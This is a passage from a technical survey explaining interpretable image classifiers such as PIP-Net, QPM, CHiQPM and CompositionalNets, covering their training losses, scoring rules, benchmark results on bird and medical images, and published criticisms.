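Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) developed PIP-Net in response to a problem with ProtoPNet, whose matched patches often don't look alike. They blame earlier networks' assumption that images of the same class contain the same prototypes. Their counterexample is a set of clip-art pictures in which two children are happy if there is a sun or a dog, and sad otherwise. A network that pulls all "happy" pictures towards the same prototypes could learn a single prototype for both suns and dogs. It would classify the pictures perfectly, but nobody could tell from the patches what they had in common.

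PIP-Net therefore learns which patches look alike before it learns any classes. The paper's claim to global interpretability is that "the set of learned prototypes shows the entire reasoning of the model." To understand the model, a reader would need only the prototypes and a scoring sheet that links them to classes.

### Learning prototypes from two views of an image

PIP-Net has no separate prototype vectors, so it needs no projection step. Each of the numbers that a CNN computes at a position serves as the raw score of one prototype. There are 2,048 of them with ResNet-50 and 768 with ConvNeXt-tiny, a more recent CNN. At every position, a softmax function turns the raw scores $a_d$ into shares that add up to 1:

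$$z_d=\frac{e^{a_d}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}.$$

If one raw score is clearly the largest, it takes nearly the whole share, and the patch effectively belongs to that prototype.

Training begins without class labels. The procedure alters each photograph in two different ways, both mild enough that a person would still find the results similar. The alignment loss then compares the shares $z'_i$ and $z''_i$ that the two views give at each of $N$ positions:

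$$L_A=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\,(z'_i\cdot z''_i).$$

With only two prototypes, a patch that has shares (1, 0) in both views has a loss of 0, because the product is 1. If both views give (0.5, 0.5), the product is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69, even though the views agree. The loss is therefore lowest when the network assigns both views of a patch entirely to the same prototype.

A network could bring this loss to zero by assigning every patch of every image to one prototype. A second loss prevents that. With $p_{b,d}$ for the largest share of prototype $d$ anywhere in photograph $b$, $D$ for the number of prototypes and $\epsilon$ for a small constant, it is

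$$L_T=-\frac1D\sum_{d=1}^{D}\log\Big(\tanh\Big(\sum_b p_{b,d}\Big)+\epsilon\Big),$$

where $b$ runs over the photographs that the network processes together in one training step. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. A prototype that is fully present in one photograph costs 0.27, and one that is present in three costs 0.005, but one that is absent from all of them costs a great deal. Every prototype thus has to turn up somewhere, but sky can still turn up far more often than a red crest.

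After ten passes through the training images, Nauta and colleagues add the usual penalty for wrong classifications and train the whole network for 60 more. From then on, the class labels also shape the prototypes, which matters for the main objection to PIP-Net.

### Adding up the points

The largest share $p_d$ is also what enters the class score. It lies between 0 and 1 and measures how clearly prototype $d$ is present somewhere in the photograph. The score of class $c$ is

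$$\text{score}_c=\sum_d w_{cd}\,p_d,\qquad w_{cd}\ge 0.$$

Here is a small scoring sheet with invented numbers for three red birds, filled in for photographs of a scarlet tanager, a summer tanager and a car.

| Prototype | Points for scarlet tanager | Points for summer tanager | Points for cardinal | Presence in scarlet tanager photo | Presence in summer tanager photo | Presence in car photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
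| Red breast | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Black wing | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pointed crest | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

In the first photograph, the scarlet tanager gets 3 × 1.0 + 4 × 0.9 = 6.6 points, the summer tanager 5.0 and the cardinal 3.0. In the second, the summer tanager scores highest, with 4.5 points against 2.7 for each of the others. Since no weight is negative, a black wing can't count against the summer tanager. Instead, the summer tanager gets more points for the red breast, so it outscores the scarlet tanager when there is no black wing.

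Most entries in a real sheet are zero because Nauta and colleagues replace each score $s$ with $\log(s^2+1)$, during training only. Raising the winning score from 6 to 7 then adds 0.30, while lowering another class's score from 1 to 0 subtracts 0.69. Training therefore strongly favors removing small weights that give points to the wrong classes. With ResNet-50, 99.7% of the weights end up at zero, leaving about 1,200 of the original 409,600, or roughly six per species.

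The scoring sheet records whether a prototype is present but not how many times it appears, so it would fail to distinguish classes that differ only in how many spots or wheels they have.

### When no prototype is present

The car in the example scores 0.4 for cardinal and 0 for the tanagers. An ordinary classifier would convert such scores into probabilities that add up to 1, which hides how low they are. In an example from Nauta and colleagues, scores of 0.12, 0.65 and 0.21 become probabilities of 26%, 45% and 29%. PIP-Net reports the raw scores, so a user can set a minimum for each class and treat an image that reaches none of them as "none of these".

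To test this, they set the minimums so that 95% of images of the kind the network had learned would pass. A PIP-Net trained on CUB then let through 1.1% of car photographs and 8.1% of photographs of cats and dogs. A PIP-Net trained on 37 breeds of cats and dogs let through 0.9% of the cars and 12.9% of the birds. A bird from outside CUB's 200 species would probably be harder for the CUB network to reject than a car, cat or dog, since it has a beak, wings and feathers like the birds the network learned.

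### Arranging prototypes in a tree or a shared pool

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) introduced ProtoTree, an earlier attempt at a readable global explanation that arranges prototypes as a series of yes-or-no questions. Each branching point of the tree holds one prototype. If $r$ is the distance from that prototype to the closest patch in the photograph, a fraction $e^{-r}$ of the photograph's weight goes right ("present") and the rest goes left ("absent"). At a distance of 0.1, about 90% goes right. The fractions multiply along each path, and every endpoint contributes its class probabilities in proportion to the weight that reaches it.

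The tree sends each photograph down every path at once, which is hard to follow, but keeping only the endpoint with the most weight gave the same answer in 99.9% of cases. A reader can therefore treat the tree as a series of questions, with an average of 8.3 per path. In one explanation, the tree identifies a scarlet tanager by its red chest, black wing and lack of a black stripe near the eye. The tree started with 511 prototypes, and removing branches that had learned nothing useful left about 202.

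The tree also shows some of the model's flaws. One branch uses a green leaf to separate the gray catbird from the black tern, because the terns in the training photographs are usually surrounded by sky or water. The questions near the top, which the most photographs pass through, are often the least clear, probably because a single patch has to split a large and varied group of species in two.

ProtoPool (2022) uses fewer prototypes by sharing them between species. As Schlinge and colleagues describe it, every species has a set number of slots, and each slot starts as a mixture of all the prototypes in the pool. Training narrows each mixture to one prototype, and a penalty discourages a species from using the same prototype twice. ProtoPool also changes the presence score to a prototype's highest similarity in the photograph minus its average, so a prototype that matches every patch equally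 well scores close to zero.

The PIP-Net paper compares the designs on CUB. In the table, purity is the share of a prototype's ten best-matching patches that contain the same marked bird part.

| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes in the model | Prototypes in one decision | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 46% |
| ProtoTree | 82.2% | 202 | 8.3 | 14% |
| ProtoPool | 85.5% | 202 | 202 | 36% |
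| PIP-Net with ResNet-50 | 82.0% | 731 | 12 | 65% |
| PIP-Net with ConvNeXt-tiny | 84.3% | 495 | 10 | 93% |

At one minute per prototype, someone could study all of ProtoTree's or ProtoPool's prototypes in under three and a half hours, while PIP-Net's would take eight or twelve. ProtoTree also has the shortest rule, but its components are the vaguest because its prototypes are the least consistent in the table. ProtoPool's short list is also misleading, because a single decision uses much of the pool. Its accuracy is in doubt too, since Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) could not reproduce it in *QPM* and measured 79.4%.

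PIP-Net's list is longer, but only a few of its prototypes matter for any one photograph. The ResNet-50 version finds 12 prototypes in an average photograph, and only five of them add to the predicted species' score.

### How well the prototypes match bird parts

A purity of 93% is striking for a network trained without part labels. Pre-training alone gave 60%, already more than any of the older networks in the table. PIP-Net also did well on PartImageNet, a collection of images of 158 kinds of object with their parts marked. Nauta and colleagues counted every patch in which a prototype was more than half present and found that, on average, 92% of a prototype's patches overlapped the same part. Some of the remaining prototypes still make sense to a person but don't correspond to a part, such as "anything bright blue" or human skin.

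On CUB, however, purity describes only a prototype's ten best matches, and a prototype that is reliable on those can still be erratic elsewhere. That may be why PIP-Net's consistency was low when Schlinge and colleagues scored it over the whole test set. They also gave the network a coarser grid than the original (7 × 7 positions instead of 28 × 28), which probably contributed. When they changed the colours, blurred the image or added noise, PIP-Net's prototypes stayed in place better than those of ProtoPNet and ProtoPool. PIP-Net's training on pairs of views rewards roughly this kind of stability.

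None of these scores rules out leakage. The finer grid requires smaller steps in the last layers of ResNet-50, which cuts the receptive field to about 240 pixels, still wider than the photograph.

### Switching off prototypes in medical images

The sheet's most practical advantage is that people can edit it. Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, using a public collection of skin photographs with a known flaw. Half of the images of benign lesions contain coloured calibration patches, and none of the malignant ones do, so a classifier can learn that a coloured patch means "benign".

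PIP-Net did learn this. The researchers identified 43 prototypes that often activated on the patches, then pasted patches into photographs of malignant lesions. Accuracy on those photographs fell from 67.0% to 9.1%. When they set the weights of the 43 prototypes to zero, without retraining, accuracy recovered to 65.7%. Accuracy on the full test set fell only slightly, from 94.1% to 93.5%.

This is better evidence than a plausible picture, because the decisions changed as predicted when the researchers changed the components. But the researchers already knew about the patches and used masks of the patches to find the prototypes. They argue that a person could have found these prototypes by eye, since the model had only 119.

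Their work on hip X-rays comes closer to a real discovery. Looking through the prototypes, they noticed that 20 of the 42 that counted towards "fracture" responded only to one camera angle. The hospital uses that angle only for emergency patients who can't move, and these patients often have a broken hip. When they switched those prototypes off, the model had no other evidence for about half of the X-rays taken from that angle, so it gave them zero points and abstained.

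By reading the prototypes, the researchers also found problems in the data, including ankle X-rays with casts, which should have been excluded, and an image labeled "normal" that showed metal hardware. With a trauma surgeon's help, they matched several ankle prototypes to common fracture sites, but others were harder to interpret. The strongest fracture prototype for hips sits on the joint, often slightly above the break, and the researchers could only suggest that it responds to signs of worn bone.

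Tests of this kind are rare. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 101 papers on prototypes in medical imaging. Only 26 offered explanations based on parts or cases, and only four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful.

Results with PIP-Net in medicine have been mixed. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) reports a version for chest X-rays that produced usable output for only two of 14 labels. The other 12 scored zero on every measure, including sensitivity and specificity. A classifier that always answers "no" has perfect specificity, so the zeros suggest that something went wrong in training or evaluation. They are weak evidence about scoring sheets, and Schlinge and colleagues did not have this problem when they trained PIP-Net to assign several labels to each animal photograph.

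There is little direct evidence from users. Geerdink (2025) tested an interface for medical images with several models, including two versions of PIP-Net. Users preferred a YOLO model, which draws boxes around what it detects. Preference is a weak measure because people can like an explanation without being able to predict the model's answers.

### Prototypes that detect a single species

A scoring sheet can be very short and still explain almost nothing. Suppose a network has 200 prototypes, each of which detects a different species, and each species has a single nonzero weight. Then 99.5% of the weights would be zero, and one prototype would account for each decision. But the entry for the scarlet tanager would just be "scarlet tanager detector: 5 points". The deep network would have identified the species before the sheet was used, and the reader would not learn how.

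Norrenbrock and colleagues argue that PIP-Net tends toward prototypes that few species share. Its training encourages the model to use few prototypes per species but makes up to 2,048 available, so there is little pressure to share them. In the ResNet-50 version, about 1,200 weights are spread over 731 prototypes, so the average prototype gives points to fewer than two species.

They measured the drift with a class-independence score. For each prototype, they added up its activation over all the training photographs and found the share that came from its strongest class. The score is one minus the average share. With $A_{jc}$ for the total activation of prototype $j$ on photographs of class $c$ and $M$ prototypes in all,

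$$\tau=1-\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max_c\frac{A_{jc}}{\sum_k A_{jk}}.$$

PIP-Net scored 75.6% on CUB, which means its average prototype got 24.4% of its activation from one of the 200 species. ProtoPool's average prototype got 3.1% from one species. PIP-Net did worse on a dataset of 196 car types, where its average prototype got 37.1% of its activation from one type. Some of its prototypes got 99% from a single class.

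The paper also lists 12 features per class for PIP-Net, which seems to be a mistake. Nauta and colleagues report 12 as the number of prototypes present in an average photograph, counted across all classes. The number per class is about six, which if anything strengthens the objection.

PIP-Net's scoring sheet makes it hard to see how two similar species differ. Norrenbrock and colleagues took the 25 pairs of species whose marked attributes were most alike and checked whether the networks' weights for each pair were alike too. On a scale where 100% would match the attributes, PIP-Net scored 6.7% and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 34.0%. Two nearly identical birds therefore have almost nothing in common on PIP-Net's sheet, so comparing their entries won't reveal that they differ only in, say, eye colour.

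High purity doesn't refute this objection. CUB has about 30 test photographs per species, so a prototype's ten best matches could all show the same species, and a detector for that species' head would get a perfect score. The 93% purity figure is also for the ConvNeXt version, while Norrenbrock and colleagues tested the ResNet-50 version, whose purity is 65%.

Still, the average prototype is very different from the detectors in the imaginary network. About three quarters of its activation comes from species other than its strongest. The average photograph also contains seven prototypes that give no points to the predicted species, which wouldn't happen if every prototype responded to a single species. It is also easy to tell whether a PIP-Net prototype is present or absent. Norrenbrock and colleagues measured how cleanly each feature's values separate into a high group and a low group, and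 PIP-Net scored 99.5%, the best of the seven networks they compared.

A prototype that responds to only one class can be informative too, if it picks out one visible feature of that class. This is clearest when the classes are broad. In a collection of bone X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", PIP-Net learned separate prototypes for metal plates, screws and shoulder prostheses. All of them count towards "abnormal", and a doctor learns much more from them than from the label. When the classes are narrow, as with 200 similar bird species, a prototype that responds only to the head of a scarlet tanager adds little to the name of the bird.

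## How QPM writes every class as five shared features

In the paper that criticised PIP-Net's single-species prototypes, Norrenbrock and colleagues proposed an alternative, the Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model (QPM), which has far fewer features than classes. For the 200 species in CUB it has 50 features, and every species has exactly five of them. If $S_c$ is the set of five features that belong to class $c$, and $f_d$ is the activation of feature $d$, the score is

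$$\text{score}_c=\sum_{d\in S_c} f_d.$$

All five features count equally, so a reader has no weights to learn. The combining rule for CUB is a list of 1,000 yes-or-no links, five for each of the 200 classes, whereas the last layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 has 409,600 weights. At one minute per feature, someone could look through all of QPM's features in under an hour, compared with 33 hours for ProtoPNet. Norrenbrock and colleagues take the number five from the bottom of George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can keep about seven things in mind at once, give or take two.

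QPM grew out of two earlier models from the same group. The SLDD-Model (2022) also cut a trained network down to 50 features with about five per class, but it gave every link its own weight, possibly negative, and added a constant to every class's score. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) reduced the links to positive, negative or neutral. In both models, some classes have more features than others, which makes their descriptions awkward to compare. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Norrenbrock and colleagues also found 14 pairs of classes with nearly identical descriptions in the SLDD-Model and nine in Q-SENN.

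### Choosing the features and the links

Training starts with an ordinary network, such as ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features. It adds a feature diversity loss to the usual penalty for wrong answers. This loss is lower when the strongest features peak in different places.

A solver then picks 50 features and links them to classes in a single optimisation. Let $s_d=1$ if the solver keeps feature $d$, and $w_{cd}=1$ if it links that feature to class $c$; otherwise they are 0. The solver maximises

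$$\sum_{c,d} a_{cd}\,w_{cd}\,s_d\;-\;\sum_{d,d'} r_{dd'}\,s_d\,s_{d'}\;+\;\sum_d b_d\,s_d.$$

Here $a_{cd}$ is the correlation, across the training images, between the activation of feature $d$ and the presence of class $c$. The second term penalises redundancy: $r_{dd'}$ is large if two features correlate with the same classes, and 0 for all but the most similar pairs. The last term is a bonus for features whose activation concentrates on a small spot. The problem is quadratic because the first two terms multiply unknowns together. There are three constraints:

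$$\sum_d s_d=50,\qquad \sum_d w_{cd}\,s_d=5\ \text{ for every } c,\qquad \sum_d w_{cd}\,w_{c'd}\,s_d<5\ \text{ for every } c\ne c'.$$

The third prevents two classes from having the same five features, in which case their scores would always tie.

A case with four features and two classes is small enough to solve by hand. The invented correlations below are for two cowbird species from a larger collection. The solver has to keep three of the four features and assign two of them to each species.

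| Feature | Correlation with bronzed cowbird | Correlation with shiny cowbird |
|---|---|---|
| Black wing | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Black back | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Red eye | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Purple sheen | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Suppose the solver keeps the wing, the back and the red eye. Both species correlate best with the wing and the back, which would total 1.1 + 1.1 = 2.2, but the third constraint rules out identical descriptions. The best permitted choice gives the bronzed cowbird the wing and the red eye (1.0) and the shiny cowbird the wing and the back (1.1), for a total of 2.1. Keeping the purple sheen instead of the red eye also gives 2.1. Keeping only one of the two black features, plus the eye and the sheen, gives 1.9.

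So based on the correlations alone, the solver would keep both black features, although they are nearly interchangeable. Now let $r$ be 1 for that pair and 0 for every other pair. The double sum counts the pair twice, so keeping both subtracts 2 and the total falls from 2.1 to 0.1. Keeping only the wing and keeping only the back now tie at 1.9, and the locality bonus breaks the tie. If the wing feature is more concentrated and gets a bonus of 0.1, the solver keeps the wing, the eye and the sheen. The bronzed cowbird becomes "black wing, red eye" and the shiny cowbird becomes "black wing, purple sheen".

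This toy problem has 24 candidate solutions. At full size, there are more than $10^{100}$ ways just to choose the features. With some constraints relaxed, a commercial solver takes about three and a half hours for CUB and eleven for ImageNet. To test the effect of relaxing them, Norrenbrock and colleagues spent three days on the unrelaxed problem. The objective improved by 0.5%, but the resulting networks were 0.1 percentage points less accurate.

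In the last stage, the links stay fixed while the rest of the network trains for another 40 passes through the images. The features adapt to the classes they are now linked to.

### Why the features have to be shared

With 1,000 links and 50 features, the average feature belongs to 20 species. A detector for scarlet tanagers alone would not help identify the other 19, so training pushes each feature towards something that all its species show. Fifty features allow about 2.1 million different sets of five, so there are plenty of possible descriptions.

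Norrenbrock and colleagues expect the "something" to be a general trait, such as a red eye or a black wing. That is the easiest solution if the 20 species share a trait. But a feature could also respond to red eyes in some of its species and striped wings in the rest, and the links would be the same.

### Comparing two classes

Because every description has the same size and no weights, the difference between two classes is a simple subtraction in which the shared features cancel:

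$$\text{score}_c-\text{score}_{c'}=\sum_{d\in S_c\setminus S_{c'}} f_d\;-\sum_{d\in S_{c'}\setminus S_c} f_d.$$

In a QPM trained on ImageNet, Rottweiler and Doberman share four of their five features and differ only in a head feature. The network's preference between the two breeds therefore depends only on which head feature is more active. One can predict from this that the network will have trouble when the head is hidden, and Norrenbrock and colleagues show a Doberman with a hidden head that the network mistakes for a Rottweiler. They also show that the network confuses the black and tan coonhound, which has both head features, with the other two breeds when a photograph shows little besides the head.

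The description implies these errors, but the evidence is a few chosen photographs of two breeds, which the network classifies correctly 87% of the time. There is no count of how often a hidden head leads to a mistake. The description also doesn't predict which breed will be mistaken for the other. QPM rescales each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread, so an absent feature contributes a negative constant instead of zero, and the constant differs between features. If both head features are absent, these constants, which the five-feature description leaves out, can decide the breed.

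Pairs of classes that differ in a single feature are rare in QPM. On CUB, they make up only about 26 of the 19,900 possible pairs of species. Two sets of five features drawn at random from 50 would share half a feature on average, so a typical comparison involves about nine features, which makes it much harder to take in than a comparison of two dog heads.

### Accuracy and three measures of the features

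The short rule costs little accuracy. The last three columns of the table are for CUB.

| Network | Accuracy on CUB | Accuracy on cars | Accuracy on ImageNet | Class-independence | Contrastiveness | Structural grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% | 98.0% | 74.4% | 34.0% |
| SLDD-Model | 84.5% | 91.1% | 72.7% | 96.2% | 87.2% | 29.2% |
| Q-SENN | 84.7% | 91.5% | 74.3% | 95.5% | 93.0% | 23.4% |
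| QPM | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% | 97.0% | 96.0% | 47.9% |

Requiring exactly five features per class raised accuracy on CUB above the 84.3% reached with an average of five.

Class-independence, the measure on which PIP-Net scored 75.6%, is the average share of a feature's activation that comes from outside its strongest class. A feature that responded equally to 20 species and to nothing else would get 5% of its activation from each and score 95%. A higher score isn't better, since it means that the feature also responds to species it isn't used to classify. An ordinary ResNet-50 has the highest score in the table because its features respond a little to almost everything. A feature that responds to 20 species for several unrelated reasons would also score 95%, so the measure can't distinguish it from one that responds to a single shared trait.

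Contrastiveness measures how clearly a feature is either on or off. For each of $M$ features, Norrenbrock and colleagues fit two bell curves, $\mathcal N_1^d$ and $\mathcal N_2^d$, to its values across all images and compute how much the curves overlap:

$$\text{contrastiveness}=\frac1M\sum_{d=1}^{M}\big(1-\text{overlap}(\mathcal N_1^d,\mathcal N_2^d)\big).$$

A high score makes it reasonable to say that a feature is "present" in a photograph. On ImageNet, QPM's score drops to 89.3%, below those of its two predecessors.

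Structural grounding is the test on 25 pairs of similar species in which PIP-Net scored 6.7%. If $C$ is the set of pairs, $\psi^{\text{true}}$ the cosine similarity between two species' marked attributes and $\psi^{\text{model}}$ the similarity between their descriptions, the score is

$$\text{structural grounding}=\frac{\sum_{C}\psi^{\text{model}}}{\sum_{C}\psi^{\text{true}}}.$$

In QPM, $\psi^{\text{model}}$ is the number of shared features divided by five, and it can't exceed 0.8 because two species never share all five. A score of 47.9% means that even the most similar species share at most 2.4 features on average. That is better than the other networks in the table, but many near-identical birds still have rather different descriptions. Structural grounding also measures only the relations between classes, so four features that meant nothing to a person would score just as high if the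 right species shared them.

A test with misleading backgrounds gives some independent evidence about whether the features respond to the bird or the scenery. In TravelingBirds, a modified version of CUB, all training photographs of a species have the same type of scenery behind the bird, and the test photographs have other types. ResNet-50 classifies 33.8% of the test photographs correctly, and QPM 64.7%. Changing the solver's bonus to favour features that peak away from the image's edges raises QPM's accuracy to 68.9%. Limiting each class to five weights isn't enough to produce the improvement, since a model that does this with the ordinary network's unchanged features gets only 35.6%.

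### CHiQPM and sets of similar classes

In *CHiQPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) aim to make comparisons like the Rottweiler–Doberman one common. Their Calibrated Hierarchical QPM adds a solver constraint that ranks pairs of classes by how similarly they correlate with the features. On CUB, it requires at least 100 pairs to have descriptions that differ in exactly one feature, so each species has one such close neighbour on average.

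If two species share four of their five features, only the fifth can separate them, so during training the usual penalty for wrong answers acts almost entirely on that one. In a small example with typical activations, the training signal on the distinguishing feature was about 4,000 times as strong as on the shared ones. This makes the feature start responding to anything typical of its species. To counter this, CHiQPM adds a loss that rewards high activation in all of the correct class's features and low activation in all the others. It also sets negative activations to zero, which removes QPM's hidden constants.

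Accuracy rose slightly, to 85.3% on CUB and 91.9% on cars. On ImageNet it rose to 75.3%, which more than halves the gap to ResNet-50. On CUB, contrastiveness is 99.9% and structural grounding is 75.0%, which is close to the maximum possible when descriptions must differ. Part of the gain in structural grounding comes from the solver's new requirement to give similar classes similar descriptions.

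The other addition is a hierarchy for each image. CHiQPM orders the predicted class's features by how active they are in the photograph, and does the same for every other class. At level 1, the answer is the set of all classes whose strongest feature is the same as the predicted class's. At level 2, the two strongest must agree, in the same order, and so on. On CUB, the sets shrink quickly:

| Level | Average number of species in the set | Sets that contain the right species |
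|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2 | 96.5% |
| 2 | 4.4 | 93.8% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 91.6% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 89.5% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 85.3% |

In one example, a smaller model with three features per species classifies a photograph of a bronzed cowbird whose red eye is pale and hard to see. The eye feature is barely active but the other two are clearly active, so the network returns five species of black bird, including the right one. A person can see that the network didn't narrow the list further because it barely detected the red eye, which would have distinguished the bronzed cowbird from the other four.

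The hierarchy is a local explanation because the order of the features changes from image to image. Norrenbrock and colleagues also tried a fixed order for each species, which a reader would only have to learn once, but it worked less well. Even at level 1, only 89.7% of the sets contained the right species.

Conformal prediction, a statistical method that guarantees a maximum error rate, determines the size of the set. Every class gets a score for how badly it fits the image. In the simplest version, the score is minus the total activation of the features the class shares with the predicted class, counting down from the top of the hierarchy until the two differ. Suppose the predicted class's features have activations of 3, 2 and 1. The predicted class scores −6, a class that shares only the first two features scores −5, and one that shares only the first scores −3. If the threshold is −4,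 the set contains the first two classes but not the third.

The threshold comes from ten held-out photographs per species. For an error rate of 10%, it is the value that the right species meets in 90% of them. The set then contains the right species for at least 90% of new photographs from the same source, on average. This guarantee doesn't apply separately to each species or difficult photograph. The final version of the score also accounts for the feature at which two classes diverge and limits how far up the hierarchy the set can reach.

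The resulting sets compare well with those of standard methods when the target is modest. Here are the average numbers of species per set on CUB, alongside those for THR and APS, two standard methods that build sets from the same network's scores. THR is designed to keep sets small, and APS to keep reliability even across easy and hard images.

| Target coverage | CHiQPM's hierarchy | THR | APS |
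|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| 92.5% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 9.1 | 2.4 | 11.3 |

At 95%, a user has to consider nine species instead of two or three, but the species in the set resemble each other more than those in the other methods' sets, and the user can see the rule that selected them. Some users, such as a birdwatcher with a field guide, might well prefer the shorter list.

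### Features with more than one meaning

A QPM feature may not mean the same thing in every image. Norrenbrock and colleagues did not measure whether individual features match human concepts, because they expected some to be polysemantic and knew of no good way to test for it. One feature that separates the bronzed from the shiny cowbird appears to detect the red eye. Among photographs of just these two species, its activation rises by almost four times its mean when people have marked a red eye. Across all 200 species, that sensitivity largely disappears because the feature responds to other things in less similar birds, so "red eye" is an accurate name for the feature when comparing the two cowbirds but not as a global explanation.

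The CHiQPM paper does measure single features. Its feature alignment score takes the difference in a feature's average activation between photographs with and without an attribute, divides it by the feature's overall average, and keeps the best result among CUB's 312 attributes. CHiQPM improves on QPM, scoring 3.8 against 1.9, but a feature can do well on its best attribute and still respond to something else. Features that are inactive in most photographs also have a low average to divide by, so some of the gain may come from features being active less often. When Norrenbrock and colleagues replaced the new loss with an ordinary penalty on activation, the score still reached 3.4, compared with 3.0 without either.

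More direct evidence came a year later from *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), which trained QPMs on a mixture of CUB and the car photographs, with 50 features in total. Birds and cars have almost nothing in common except colour, and each car model comes in many colours. Yet many features belonged to both birds and cars, so they must have had at least two meanings. The paper reports similar behaviour on ordinary datasets, including ImageNet, and in every architecture tested.

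Training does little to prevent unrelated classes from sharing a feature. Suppose that a feature belongs to both gulls and estate cars. When a gull activates it, the score for estate cars also rises, but it stays far below the score for gulls because the other four estate car features are inactive. Training therefore barely penalizes the overlap. The problem gets worse with more classes. On ImageNet, the average feature belongs to 100 classes, and Norrenbrock and colleagues concede that no person could name one concept that matters equally to all of them.

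MonoQPM tries to split such features after training. For each feature, it takes the correctly classified training images from the classes that use it and records which units in the earlier layers were active. It compresses these records to a single number per image and looks for clusters. Each cluster becomes a separate concept, and each class keeps only the concepts that its images show. On the mixed dataset, this separated birds from cars in every feature that both had used. It also reduced the number of unlikely classes in the sets. On ImageNet, APS sets with 88% coverage were 66% as large as before.

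The smaller sets are good evidence that the original features mixed separate meanings, but weaker evidence that the new concepts explain decisions. To keep the network's top answer unchanged, MonoQPM uses the highest-scoring class to decide which meaning of a feature applies. If a gull class scores highest, the feature counts as its gull concept. The decision therefore partly determines the concept that is supposed to explain it. The compression step also uses class labels, which makes it easier to find clusters that separate birds from cars.

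### What a reader can do with five features

A reader can tell from the list alone which classes the network treats as similar and which features distinguish them. That is enough to spot a bad rule before anyone uses the network, such as one that separates two diseases only by a feature that responds to the scanner's label. The list is also enough to anticipate some errors, as with the hidden dog's head. To predict how the network will classify a new photograph, the reader must estimate the activations too, which requires knowing what each feature detects.

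That knowledge comes from looking at examples. The network identifies a feature only by number, such as "feature 24", and a person names it "beak" after looking at the heat maps. The car prototypes that passed for bird parts in ProtoViT show how easily people find a plausible name.

The heat maps have improved. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) applies the method to the unchanged patch features of DINOv2, with a small trainable network in between. On average, 95.0% of the activation behind a decision falls on or right next to the bird, compared with 82.9% for a QPM built on ResNet-50. With 50 features and five per species, the model reaches 88.3% accuracy on uncropped CUB photographs, compared with 87.9% for an ordinary linear layer on DINOv2's class token. Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird share four features, and the feature that distinguishes Brewer's blackbird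 peaks on the beak, where birdwatchers also look.

A feature that peaks on the beak may still contain information leaked from the rest of the image. Zimmermann and colleagues got lower accuracy with a larger version of DINOv2, and they suspect that its patches contain too little information about the rest of the image. If they are right, the method's accuracy depends partly on leakage. A more basic problem on ImageNet is that one CHiQPM feature puts much of its activation on the same patch position in many photographs.

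A list of five present features also can't express an absence. If every species but one had a black beak, it would be natural to describe the exception as having "no black beak", which the SLDD-Model and Q-SENN could represent with a negative link. QPM would have to assign the black-beak feature to all the other species or find another feature that marks the exception. This limitation hasn't noticeably reduced accuracy on the datasets tested so far.

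Norrenbrock and colleagues write that a user who has seen the cowbird descriptions could predict how the network will respond to a pale eye. They left studies with people for future work, though these would be the most important test. The claim that QPM and CHiQPM are simulatable therefore rests on the shortness of the rule and on examples the researchers picked themselves.

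## How CompositionalNets combine a part dictionary with a spatial layout

CompositionalNets use the positions of parts to compute a class score, whereas ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and QPM discard them first. The combining rules of those three networks therefore don't penalise a car for having its wheels on the roof. In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020) replaced the last layers of a CNN with a probability model that stores, for every class and viewpoint, how likely each part is at each position. Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020) extended the work in a longer article with the same title. The main aim was to recognise partly hidden (occluded) objects, so there is much more evidence about accuracy than about interpretability.

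### A part dictionary and four layouts per class

CompositionalNets build the dictionary by clustering the patch features of all training images. The procedure scales the features to length one and groups those that point in similar directions. The centre of each group becomes a part. *Combining Compositional Models and Deep Networks For Robust Object Classification under Occlusion* (Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version with 50 parts for each of 12 classes, or 600 in total. Nobody labels the parts, but the patches closest to a given centre often look alike. The patches for one part show the tail fin of an aeroplane, and those for others show the side of a school bus or the top of a bicycle wheel.

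The early version recorded only whether a part was present at a position. In *Localizing Occluders with Compositional Convolutional Networks*, Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2019) found that this yes-or-no coding threw away information needed to tell an object from whatever covers it. They replaced it with a graded likelihood. For the patch feature $f_i$ at position $i$ and the direction $\mu_k$ of part $k$, it is

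$$p(f_i\mid k)=\frac{e^{\sigma\,\mu_k\cdot f_i}}{Z(\sigma)}.$$

This is a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. The constant $\sigma$ sets how narrow the curve is, and $Z(\sigma)$ is the same for every part. The experiments use $\sigma=30$, which makes a perfect match ($\mu_k\cdot f_i=1$) about 20 times as likely as a match of 0.9.

The layout says which parts to expect where. Let $\alpha^m_{i,k,y}$ be the probability of part $k$ at position $i$ when the photograph shows class $y$ from viewpoint $m$. At each position these probabilities add up to 1 over the dictionary, and the likelihood of the patch feature is

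$$p(f_i\mid y,m)=\sum_k \alpha^m_{i,k,y}\;p(f_i\mid k).$$

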